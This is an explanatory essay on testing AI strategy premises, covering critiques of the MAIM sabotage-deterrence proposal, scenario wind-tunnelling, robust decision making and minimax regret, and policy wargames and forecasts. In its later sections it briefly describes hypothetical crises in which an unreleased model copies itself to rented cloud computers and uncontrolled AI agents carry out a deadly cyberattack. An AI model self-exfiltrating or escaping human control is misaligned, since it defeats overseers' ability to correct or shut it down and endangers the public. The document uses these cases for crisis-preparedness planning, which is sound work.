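The first of these critiques, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), contains what may be the most damaging objection. Even if the threat of sabotage is credible, a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well try to finish.

A little algebra shows how far this goes. Let G be the value of success to the racing state, q the chance that sabotage stops the project, and H the harm the attacker does beyond the project itself. If stopping is worth zero and the project's own cost is ignored, racing looks better whenever

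(1 − q) × G > q × H

If the attacker destroys only the project, H is zero, and racing looks better than stopping unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works nine times in ten, stopping looks better only if H is more than a ninth of G, which is a great deal of harm when G is the value of world dominance.

Abecassis makes the same point using deterrence theory. Deterrence by denial makes an action likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. Because sabotage probably can't guarantee failure, MAIM would have to rely on punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would raise the risk of war. But the algebra leaves out risk aversion, and Abecassis acknowledges that cautious leaders might give up a project that would probably fail.

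Here Hendrycks and Khoja weaken their claim most openly, writing that MAIM "does not need to prevent ASI development" to be useful (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They argue that threats could steer a determined rival towards safer methods or make it spend money on protecting its data centres. A rival that ignored every warning would reveal its intentions, and other states could then consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not say what those steps would be, although deterrence would have failed by then and a war might start. They do not expect any state to keep racing regardless of such a response, but they offer little evidence for this.

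### Red lines

A red line is a threshold that one state warns another not to cross. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt write that the United States must make clear its position on destabilising projects. The critics object that AI development has no obvious place for such a line, because a company can hand over its research to AI gradually and no single step would justify an attack. Abecassis adds that a recursion is the last possible moment to react, and might be over before anyone could.

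Hendrycks and Khoja defend recursion as a usable line, arguing that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help would clearly justify disruption. They also say that deterrence does not need exact lines, just as courts can enforce laws that require "reasonable" conduct. States can clarify their lines through talks or, if talks fail, through early and limited sabotage. They accept that a line as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be useless.

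This part of the reply is persuasive against anyone who demands a precise threshold, but less so about gradual progress, because two honest governments could disagree about whether a recursion had begun in a slow handover. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors could see these activities more easily, but a line based on computing power would have the same weakness as the licensing threshold, because developers learn to achieve more with less of it.

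### Which premises are load-bearing?

The table marks the load-bearing premises and gives an illustrative observation for each.

| Premise | Reply by Hendrycks and Khoja | Load-bearing? | Observation that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive lead | Defends it, partly by relying on rivals' fear | Yes, unless fear of losing control is enough to justify sabotage | Whether the leader's advantage in ability grows as AI takes over its research |
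| Rivals see it coming | Defends it on speed; otherwise says any race has the problem | Yes | How well intelligence agencies judge a rival's model before its release |
| Sabotage is feasible | Defends it, but aims for delay | Yes | How long a leading project takes to recover from losing a major data centre |
| Threat is credible | Says MAIM does not need retaliation; expects norms to change | Yes | How a government responds to a limited attack on an AI project |
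| Behaviour changes | Weakens the claim from preventing a race to moderating it | Yes for prevention, less so for delay | Whether a government slows or opens a project and officials privately cite the threat |
| Red lines | Defends one line and says precise ones are unnecessary | A shared understanding is; a precise line is not | Whether officials on each side, asked separately, name the same unacceptable activities |

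Delaney is the only participant to put numbers on the whole argument, using three broader premises. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that also happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three premises hold.

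These estimates are one person's judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points increases the result to 39%, and lowering each by ten reduces it to 15%. Even 39% would be a poor basis for a strategy that relied on deterrence alone, but a 25% chance of such a confrontation is high enough to prepare for.

### Strategies built on other premises

Some critics went on to propose their own strategies, much as challengers do in dialectical inquiry. Abecassis, for example, co-wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* with Scher and colleagues. The paper proposes replacing unilateral threats with a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe uses available.

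RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller took a different approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They propose that the United States prepare to withstand the arrival of advanced AI, whoever builds it first, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Mueller had co-written RAND's critique of MAIM a year earlier. Mazarr's similar proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal promises by rivals not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind.

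These plans need no threat of sabotage and no red line for triggering it, but they depend heavily on the assumption that no lead will be too sudden or too large for a well-prepared country to survive, which is the opposite of MAIM's first premise. RAND research from July 2026 offers some support with the argument that, in plausible intermediate scenarios, a country that loses the sprint could still pull ahead later through greater resilience. Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change this conclusion.

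A government would struggle to follow both approaches at once. Mazarr wants data centres hidden, dispersed and hardened, so that nobody is tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see heavy hardening as a drastic escalation. The most useful thing to find out is therefore how large a lead automated research would create, because the answer affects both plans.

### What the review did well and what it lacked

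The critics believed their own objections, and the experiments on dissent suggest that sincere criticism works better than assigning someone to play devil's advocate. RAND published its critique on 13 March 2025 and Abecassis followed on 11 April, early enough to influence how others read the proposal. The criticism also improved the argument. Khoja thought the reply perhaps made a better case for deterrence than the original paper. The reply was also more explicit about what MAIM could achieve if a rival kept racing. Abecassis and Khoja both commented when Delaney later reviewed the debate.

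But the participants never agreed on a list of premises. Wildeford and Delaney reconstructed the argument as four claims and then compared MAIM with seven features of nuclear deterrence. Abecassis used a different list of seven conditions, and Arnold worked from three steps. Hendrycks and Khoja answered the point about a saboteur's retaliation but left the victim's retaliation largely unaddressed, which would have been harder to do with one shared list.

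No independent party judged which replies had succeeded. Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which published both Arnold's critique and the reply, and he directs the centre that funds the publication. He deserves credit for publishing the critique, but he cannot be a neutral judge of his own proposal. RAND has since tried to give such debates more structure. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) aim to turn polarised arguments into concrete strategies, and another RAND team has built a mathematical model for comparing strategies in an AI race.

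Finally, no government had to decide by a given date whether to adopt MAIM, so neither side had to say what evidence would change its mind. A defence ministry considering the strategy could have asked both sides how many sites an attacker would need to destroy to delay a leading project by a year, then given the same question to engineers with maps of the data centres.

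## Can a strategy be tested against futures nobody can predict?

The case for MAIM depends heavily on how large a lead automated AI research would create, and nobody can know that yet. Governments often have to choose a policy before such questions can be answered. They can still test a policy by holding it fixed, varying the assumed future, and recording where the policy fails. Planners call this scenario stress-testing, or wind-tunnelling, because engineers test a model aircraft by holding it still and varying the airflow around it.

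A scenario describes one plausible future and usually changes several conditions at once, whereas planners using assumption-based planning mostly examine assumptions one at a time. Stress-testing a policy against scenarios can therefore show that it would withstand any single surprise but fail if two happened together.

### How a wind-tunnelling workshop runs

*The Futures Toolkit*, from the UK Government Office for Science, describes a workshop for up to 16 people that takes about two hours. The facilitator presents a set of scenarios for 20 minutes and explains the policy options for ten. Participants then split into one group per scenario. For an hour, each group imagines that its scenario has come true and rates every policy "robust", "redundant" or "in need of modification".

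In the last half hour, the facilitator enters the ratings in a table, with policies down the side and scenarios across the top. A policy that works in every scenario can go ahead, and one that works in none needs revision. If a policy works in only some scenarios, officials can modify it or keep it as a contingency plan.

The Government Office for Science's facilitator worksheet, *Policy Stress-testing* (2024), tells groups not to change a scenario to make a policy work better. Without that rule, supporters of the licence could decide that every developer in their scenario reports its computing power honestly. Even with the rule, people tend to notice whatever favours a policy they already like. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) lists this confirmation bias as a limitation of the method.

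The rating "redundant" can also cause confusion. The Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), a blank version of the table, uses "will not work" instead. A policy can be redundant because the problem has gone away, in which case officials need a way to withdraw it, but if the policy fails while the problem remains, they need a different one.

British officials can test AI strategies against the five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The scenarios combine six uncertainties, including how fast AI improves, who has access to it and how well countries cooperate. The office built its first set in 2023 from five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the incoherent ones, and experts chose the five most diverse and informative of the 13 that remained. The office does not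 assign likelihoods to the scenarios. It also leaves out any action by the UK government, so that a department can add its own policy and see what changes.

Suppose a group tests the licensing rule against three of these scenarios. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and security measures contain most harms, so the group might rate the licence redundant. Progress also slows in "Open Frontier", but many people have access to capable models and security measures contain fewer of the harms. Someone could fine-tune a downloaded model without needing a licence, so the rule would not work. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks while developers race each other and neglect safety. The licence would cover the leading projects, but evaluators might still be testing one model when the next appeared, so the rule would need to be modified.

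The Government Office for Science says that departments across the British government used the first set to stress-test policies. Outside AI, the Environment Agency describes in *Future of environmental monitoring* (2024) testing its plans, such as real-time data from networked sensors, against scenarios about wireless technology. But the Government Office for Science calls a single workshop "a rough and ready process" and says that a complex policy may need several. Two groups could also rate the same policy differently, and the table would not show which was right.

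### A stress test of five universities

Written scoring rules can make the ratings easier to check. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) tested whether the published policies of five universities in Western Australia would tell people what to do as AI systems took on more independent roles. The study used 133 public documents, including rules on assessment, privacy, research ethics and appeals. Poudyal fixed the documents, scenarios and scoring rules on 20 July 2026, before scoring anything.

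The 15 scenarios covered five areas of university life, with three levels of AI independence in each. In one area, an AI system first helps a student privately during a lecture, then attends in the student's place, and finally represents the student in an appeal without supervision. Testing each scenario against each university gave 75 cases.

Poudyal scored each case from 0 to 3 on six points: whether the documents recognised the situation, gave someone authority to decide, agreed with one another, set out a procedure, protected the people affected, and provided for revision. Poudyal did not combine the scores into a total, because clear principles cannot make up for nobody having the authority to apply them.

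A case counted as "resolved" if the documents prescribed an answer and a complete way of reaching it. It counted as "structured discretion" if they left the answer to a named decision-maker with stated criteria, a workable procedure and a route for review or appeal. Any other case was "indeterminate", unless the documents directly contradicted each other, which never happened.

| Role of the AI system | Resolved | Structured discretion | Indeterminate |
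|---|---|---|---|
| Assists a person | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Carries out a delegated task | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Acts alone | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 55 |

The documents governed 16 of 25 cases when AI assisted someone, four when a person delegated a task to it, and none when it acted alone. Those four delegation cases all concerned assessment, where universities already had detailed rules about who must do the work. The documents also covered cases where an AI system remembered a student's work within one course, but not where it built a profile across several courses, because no one was clearly responsible for that decision.

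The universities usually had someone responsible. In 50 cases, the documents named a role, such as a lecturer or committee, but didn't give enough criteria or procedure for making decisions. In 30 of these cases, this was the only serious failure. Poudyal therefore recommends connecting existing roles to criteria, procedures and appeals, and considers another list of AI principles a lower priority.

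That diagnosis depends partly on a strict scoring rule, under which a role named only in general terms counted as a serious failure. Under a more lenient rule, those 30 cases would have been "near misses", Poudyal's term for indeterminate cases with no serious failure. The total of 55 would have stayed the same, but the universities would have looked closer to a solution.

Poudyal also wrote the scenarios, scored every case and audited the scores alone. Fixing the rules in advance made it harder to adjust them to suit the results, but a second person might still have scored the cases differently.

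The study tested only public documents. A university may have good internal procedures that outsiders cannot see, or good published rules that its staff ignore. Role-play exercises could show what staff would do. The finding about AI acting alone is less surprising than it looks, because those scenarios were deliberately extreme. The drop at delegation matters more, because students can already hand many tasks to AI agents.

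### Robust decision making

People in a workshop can consider four or five futures, and a careful researcher perhaps fifteen. Robust decision making uses computers to consider hundreds or thousands. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the method in RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

In robust decision making, analysts start with a proposed policy and run a computer model many times, each time with different assumptions. They then search the results for the conditions that separate the runs in which the policy succeeds from those in which it fails, so that they can change the policy and repeat the process. Analysts usually use a model to predict what will happen, then choose the best policy for that prediction.

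*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a Southern California water agency used the method. In 2005 the agency adopted a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry out its projects. The agency counted a case as a failure if total costs were at least 20% above its original best estimate, and the plan failed in about 120 cases.

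The analysts varied six factors, and only one combination of three led to high costs: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of that rain soaking into the ground, and a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imported water. Planners who considered each factor separately could have missed the danger. The agency chose to check the gap between supply and demand every five years, respond if it grew too large, and expand water recycling and storage early. These changes cut the number of failures from 120 to 25.

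In another case, the analysis exposed an assumption that earlier results had depended on. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government promised to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. When Congress debated renewing the programme in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that, without the programme, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack.

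RAND varied that assumption along with 16 others over thousands of runs. The results depended most on how likely a very large attack was and how much Congress would pay the uninsured. If Congress paid them almost any amount, renewing the programme would save taxpayers money. Congress renewed it, and Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate. They helped develop the method, so they are judging their own work, but readers can check the argument about the hidden assumption for themselves.

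### Regret and a worked example

To compare policies across futures, analysts often calculate regret, the gap in a given future between the result of the chosen option and the result of the best available option. For strategy j in future f, RAND gives the formula as

Regret_m(j, f) = max over j′ of [Performance_m(j′, f)] − Performance_m(j, f)

The first term is the result of the strategy, j′, that does best in that future. The letter m stands for the way of valuing results. A minister might score a licence by the harm it prevents, while the founder of a small AI company might score it by the months of delay it causes. RAND calls a strategy robust if its regret stays small across many futures and several ways of valuing results.

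A simpler rule, minimax regret, comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. The decision-maker finds the largest regret for each option and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose a government is choosing between four policies. The first is the compute licence. The second is a test-based trigger, which places duties on any developer whose model shows dangerous capability on a set test. The third requires developers only to publish information about their models. The fourth is the hybrid from the dialectical inquiry example, which adds a screening test for smaller models to the licence. The table gives each policy an invented score out of 100 in three futures, with its regret in brackets.

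| Policy | Compute tracks capability | Cheap routes to capability exist | Tests are unreliable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute licence | 90 (0) | 30 (45) | 80 (0) | 45 |
| Test-based trigger | 80 (10) | 75 (0) | 45 (35) | 35 |
| Transparency duties | 50 (40) | 45 (30) | 50 (30) | 40 |
| Hybrid | 80 (10) | 60 (15) | 70 (10) | 15 |

If cheap routes exist, the test-based trigger scores highest, at 75. The licence scores 30, so its regret is 45. The hybrid is the preferred policy because its largest regret across the three futures is only 15, lower than any other policy's. A government that planned only for the most likely future would never choose the hybrid, because it is not the best policy in any of the three.

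Changing one score can change which strategy wins. If the hybrid's screening test misses many dangerous models, the hybrid might score 35 instead of 60 when cheap routes exist. Its largest regret would then rise to 40, and the test-based trigger would win with a largest regret of 35. If instead officials could adapt the licence quickly enough for it to score 65 in that future, the licence's largest regret would fall to 10, and it would beat the hybrid with its original score of 60.

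Adding a policy that nobody would choose can also change the winner. A fifth option, licensing every AI developer however small, might score 100 if cheap routes exist but only 10 in the other two futures. This would raise the best result in the middle column to 100 and the hybrid's regret there to 40. The test-based trigger's largest regret would still be 35, so it would win, although neither its scores nor the hybrid's had changed. An official who wanted the trigger could add an extreme option to produce this result.

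Minimax regret also ignores how likely each future is, so an improbable disaster can decide the result. RAND lists this among the rule's faults and prefers to show the conditions under which each strategy would do badly. In the example, the licence scores 10 points more than the hybrid in two futures and 30 points less in the third, where there are cheap routes. It therefore does better on average only if the chance of cheap routes is below 25%. Since developers already have several such routes, a minister who preferred the licence would need a good reason for putting the chance that low.

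A policy can also have low regret and still fail. Suppose cheap routes exist and tests are unreliable, and the four policies score 20, 25, 35 and 30. The hybrid's regret is only 5, its lowest in any of the futures, but it still fails, as do the other three. Analysts should also set a minimum acceptable result, much as the water agency set a limit on costs.

### Uses on AI so far

Governments and researchers have compared AI policies across scenarios, but mostly through discussion. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, for example, compares broad strategies under different assumptions about how soon advanced AI might arrive and how hard it might be to align, meaning to make it reliably act as its developers intend. A global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, but it is the least viable strategy.

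*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) surveys existing AI strategy documents and sets out six archetypal national strategies for the United States. The archetypes can help a government see what it would give up by pursuing one aim above all others. Mazarr and Agachi also recommend several "no-regret" steps as a foundation for a fuller strategy. Under the formula, a step has zero regret only if no alternative does better in any future, and none of the four policies in the table meets that standard. Policy writers usually use "no-regret" more loosely, to describe a step that would be worth taking in any likely future.

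In August 2026, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues made a more systematic attempt in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They applied the ideas behind robust decision making to the capabilities governments would need in an AI crisis. Defence planners have long used capability-based planning, in which they prepare capabilities that would help in many situations instead of preparing for the most likely threat. Mengesha and colleagues say that nobody had yet applied it seriously to AI.

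Preparing for only one threat is risky. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the UK had not prepared for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19.

Their scenarios cover four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, dangerous concentrations of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. In one possible crisis, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. A government would need to know who would detect the copy, which agency would take charge, and what legal power it had to shut the computers down.

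The team listed 65 government capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as cutting off a deployed model. For each scenario, they judged whether a capability would be needed, whether a government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated how much it would help and what harm it might cause. So far they have rated only 13 capabilities, each at most twice, and they say they treat the results as tentative.

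Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. If that holds up, a government could start on them before settling how much risk it will accept. But when the team counted only actions that could change the course of a crisis at an acceptable cost, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios. Cutting off deployed models qualified in 32%, the highest share. How a government sets priorities therefore matters most when it wants to know what would stop a crisis.

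In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were essential. A government that had built 11 of those 12 might still fail, so counting capabilities would be a misleading measure of its progress. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, and a real government would need to check which capabilities it already has.

### Does the method just move the assumptions into the model?

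A sceptic could object that the scores in the worked example are assumptions too. The government began with a doubtful claim about training compute and ended with twelve numbers that nobody had measured. Presenting them in a table can make them look more reliable than they are.

The choice of futures is also an assumption. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American emergency-planning exercise concerned terrorism, which biased the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist attacks. They concede that their own library has the same weakness. If every scenario counts equally, including more of one kind gives that kind more weight. Setting explicit weights instead requires the predictions the method is supposed to avoid.

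In 2003, RAND advised analysts to include too many futures rather than too few, because they could remove an implausible one later but could not test a policy against one they had left out. It also acknowledged that there were no widely accepted standards for judging the software that generates the futures. That difficulty is still serious for AI. The water agency could draw on data about rainfall and groundwater, but no comparable model shows how developers would respond to a licence or how much harm the licence would prevent.

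The defence is that analysts were already making assumptions, often without drawing attention to them. In the debate over terrorism insurance, the official estimates were already based on the assumption that Congress would pay nothing. RAND made this assumption easier to challenge by varying it and showing that almost any other value reversed the answer.

Running a model many times tests only the assumptions that somebody thinks to vary. If the model treats every developer as law-abiding, no number of runs will show how the strategy performs when a developer breaks the law. RAND recognises that computers can vary a number, such as the cost of training, more easily than they can vary the relationships built into a model. Critics who disagree with those relationships should help design the model, because arguing over its results would be too late.

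For most AI policies, the ranking is therefore less useful than the scores at which it changes. With the other scores fixed, the hybrid ranks first if it scores more than 40 when cheap routes exist. Two officials who give it 50 and 70 would choose the same policy, but a third who gives it 35 would choose a different one. They could start to investigate that disagreement by measuring how many dangerous models the screening test misses.

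## What can games and forecasts show about an assumption?

In a policy game about the licensing rule, people play the developers, the regulator and rival governments, and each pursues their own aims. The planner can therefore see reactions that nobody wrote down in advance, whereas developers in a computer model behave only as programmed. A forecast gives a premise a probability and a date by which everyone can check it.

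### How a game tests a premise

Suppose four people play out the licensing rule in the roles of a regulator, a large developer, a small company and a foreign government that wants AI investment. The regulator announces the threshold of 10^26 operations. The foreign government offers cheap electricity and requires no licence, so the large developer trains its next model there. The developer then sells access to the small company, which uses the model's outputs to train its own model at home, below the threshold. Two of the rule's assumptions have failed in one turn, and the first failure helped to cause the second. A scenario workshop could have found this problem only if someone had thought to write it into a scenario.

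Not all games suit this kind of test. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes four types of policy game, taken from work by Bartels. Designers use them to learn how experts picture a problem, to compare decisions under different conditions, to invent new options, or to judge players against a standard. Comparing conditions is the most direct way to test a premise. Officials could play the licensing game ten times with a rule that covers imported models and ten times with one that doesn't, then see whether fewer developers leave under the first rule.

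### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, is meant mainly for teaching. Four teams represent two governments, such as the United States and China, and two technology companies. The game's three lead facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, ran 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses two policy actions of any kind, such as a treaty or a blockade, and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. Teams commit to their moves before learning what the others chose, and they can keep moves secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

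A fourth researcher, Alexander Saeri, gave each facilitator notes on the games they had run. The facilitators separately listed the strategies and storylines they had seen recur, then sorted the lists into twelve groups in a session Saeri led. Working separately made it harder for one facilitator to influence the others, but all three had helped design the game and had compared notes for years. They had also filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, so when they report that something happened "often", they are relying partly on memory.

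Several of their findings are relevant to common assumptions in AI strategy. The last column of the table lists features of the game that may have contributed to each result.

| Premise | What happened in the games | Feature that may have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| One team will finish first and dominate | Several teams often reached transformative AI together, on the final turn | A breakthrough could become public, sometimes because the facilitator introduced it, and every team could then build on it |
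| Cutting off chips will stop a rival | Disruption slowed AI and caused instability but did not stop progress | The designers assumed a certain amount of chip production outside Taiwan |
| A developer will hold back an unsafe system | No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators offered the choice in almost every game | Teams had set conditions for victory and few or no turns left |
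| Rivals will keep an agreement to slow down | Few games produced such an agreement, and usually at least one team broke it | The facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it wanted to cheat |
| Governments will act in time | Government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared | The designers had companies race ahead unless governments acted early |

The first result is weak evidence against a decisive lead, which is the first premise of MAIM, the proposal to deter a superintelligence race by threatening sabotage. The evidence is weak because a facilitator who announces a breakthrough to everyone has already decided that leads will be short. The result on chips agrees with what Abecassis saw in other tabletop exercises, where sabotage delayed AI projects without ending them. But the length of the delay in the game depends on how much chip supply the designers left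 in place, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought they might have been too optimistic about new American chip factories.

The finding about unsafe systems is harder to dismiss. Many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to do so, and might have been expected to stop. If they would not delay deployment in a game, a company with billions of dollars at stake may not either. But a player loses nothing by gambling with humanity's survival in a game, while a chief executive has a family and a reputation to lose. Some teams did pause earlier, before the most advanced systems were within reach, and those games often went better. A programme whose strategy relies on restraint should therefore probably ask companies for it early.

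In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. MAIM relies on the threat of such an attack to deter rivals from racing. But in every game where the attack took place, the threat had failed to deter the leader, as MAIM's critics predicted. The comparison is imperfect because MAIM recommends that rivals agree on steps of escalation and let each other see their projects, and the teams had done neither.

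### The Day After exercises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are shorter and follow a tighter script. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. The goal was preparedness rather than prediction. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the total has since reached the hundreds.

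*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of the format. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, typically playing the US president's senior security advisers, and discuss what to recommend in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. In a second turn the facts change, usually for the worse, and at the end the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first answers. Notetakers record which judgements the advice depended on.

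These exercises can help show which assumptions officials' advice depends on, but they reveal little about how a rival would respond, because nobody in the room plays the enemy. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants in four runs wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If AI agents had escaped human control, they wanted China's help to lock down networks, which they could not easily combine with pre-empting China.

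In the second turn, participants receive confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A government that had already mobilised against China would now need its cooperation. Because the right response depends on the assumption about who attacked, participants asked for a faster way to trace such attacks. They also identified steps that would help regardless of who was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating possibly compromised data centres.

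In another scenario, participants' advice depended on the same disputed premise as MAIM. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report six runs in which China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support. Participants who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants also disagreed about how much time the government had, partly because they defined AGI differently.

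RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, April 2026) describes ten exercises on biological weapons with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants' advice depended on whether they thought AI merely added to existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally, and whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or to pursue the people who might misuse them.

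The licensing rule restricts models, so it already rests on one answer to that second question. An official who took part might realise that the rule needs to be defended against the alternative. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This is a good hedging action because it would help under either view, although it would not prevent an outbreak.

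The clearest failure of a premise came in three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe a fictional model called FlowGPT, which criminals use for cyberattacks. The government has funded its developer, so in the first turn officials can put pressure on the company. In the second turn, they lose that leverage because a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, which anyone can download and run.

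Any strategy that works by pressing a few developers assumes that no equivalent model is available elsewhere. The exercise cannot show how soon that assumption might fail, because the designers decided that it would fail in turn two. It did show that, when this happened, the officials had no independent way to judge the model's risks and had not agreed when an incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

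### Why a count of games is not a probability

Suppose the team in second place had attacked in 10 of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising. That rate, 23%, would describe the game and could not be taken as the chance of such an attack in a real race. The games shared most of their rules, three facilitators and many players with similar backgrounds. A small change, such as making attacks less likely to succeed, might have cut the number to two or three. Another hundred games under the old rules would give a more precise rate for the game, but not one any closer to the real risk.

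Agreement among players can mislead in the same way. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) reports on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace entire categories of workers. But the scenarios were about economic crisis and disruption, so players were responding to a problem the designers had given them. Their agreement is better evidence that existing safety nets look inadequate to people who have to rely on them than it is evidence that mass unemployment is coming.

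Players may also behave differently from the people they represent. In Intelligence Rising, those playing the Chinese government usually behaved more consistently than those playing the American one, and took safety at least as seriously. Most players came from Europe and North America, so this shows how educated Westerners imagine China's leaders. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even US citizens had trouble switching from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one. They also write that running the games made them more accepting of China winning an AI race, provided an agreement protected Western countries' autonomy. The games gave them little new evidence about how China's government would behave, though their view may still be sensible.

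A game can refute a claim that nobody would respond in a certain way. If one player finds a profitable way around the licence, that is enough reason to add an assumption to the register, even if other players rarely find it. The drafters can then look for evidence outside the game, for instance by asking real developers what a move abroad would cost them.

### Turning a premise into a dated question

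Forecasters cannot score a premise until someone specifies exactly what would make it true. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* on 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately exploring scenarios for the political backlash that might follow a disaster involving AI. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

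As worded, that prediction could never clearly fail, because people would disagree about what counts as "major". A forecaster could instead ask, "Before 9 October 2027, will a cyberattack carried out mainly by AI cut off power, water or banking for at least 100,000 people for 24 hours?" The question would also need to name who decides the answer, since investigators may dispute how much of the attack AI carried out.

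Officials can rewrite the licensing rule's assumption about smaller models in the same way: "By the end of 2028, will the government's evaluators report that a model trained with less than 10^26 operations matched trained virologists on a named set of problems?" If good forecasters put the chance at 80%, officials have a warning they can act on well before that date. The question is still narrower than the assumption, because a small model might be dangerous in some other way, or nobody might give the right model to the evaluators.

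Once the date has passed, the outcome also tests the forecaster. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Somebody who said 80% scores (0.8 − 1)^2 = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8^2 = 0.64 if it doesn't. Events with an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five, so one result proves little, and judging a forecaster takes dozens of resolved questions.

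### Asking what the policy would change

A minister who learns that there is a 20% chance of a disaster still doesn't know whether the licence would reduce that chance. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason decision-makers have made little use of forecasts. It recommends conditional questions about how an outcome would differ under different policies. For the licence, forecasters would give one probability of a serious AI-assisted attack if the government requires it and another if it does not.

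The difference between the two numbers is easy to misread, because governments tend to adopt strict rules when they are already worried. Suppose there is an even chance that an alarming incident occurs this year. After an alarm, the government adopts the licence with 80% probability, and without one, with 20% probability. Suppose also that the licence cuts the risk of a later attack by a third in both cases, from 30% to 20% after an alarm and from 6% to 4% otherwise. Forecasters who understood all this would answer:

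With the licence: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 4% = 16.8%

Without the licence: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 6% = 10.8%

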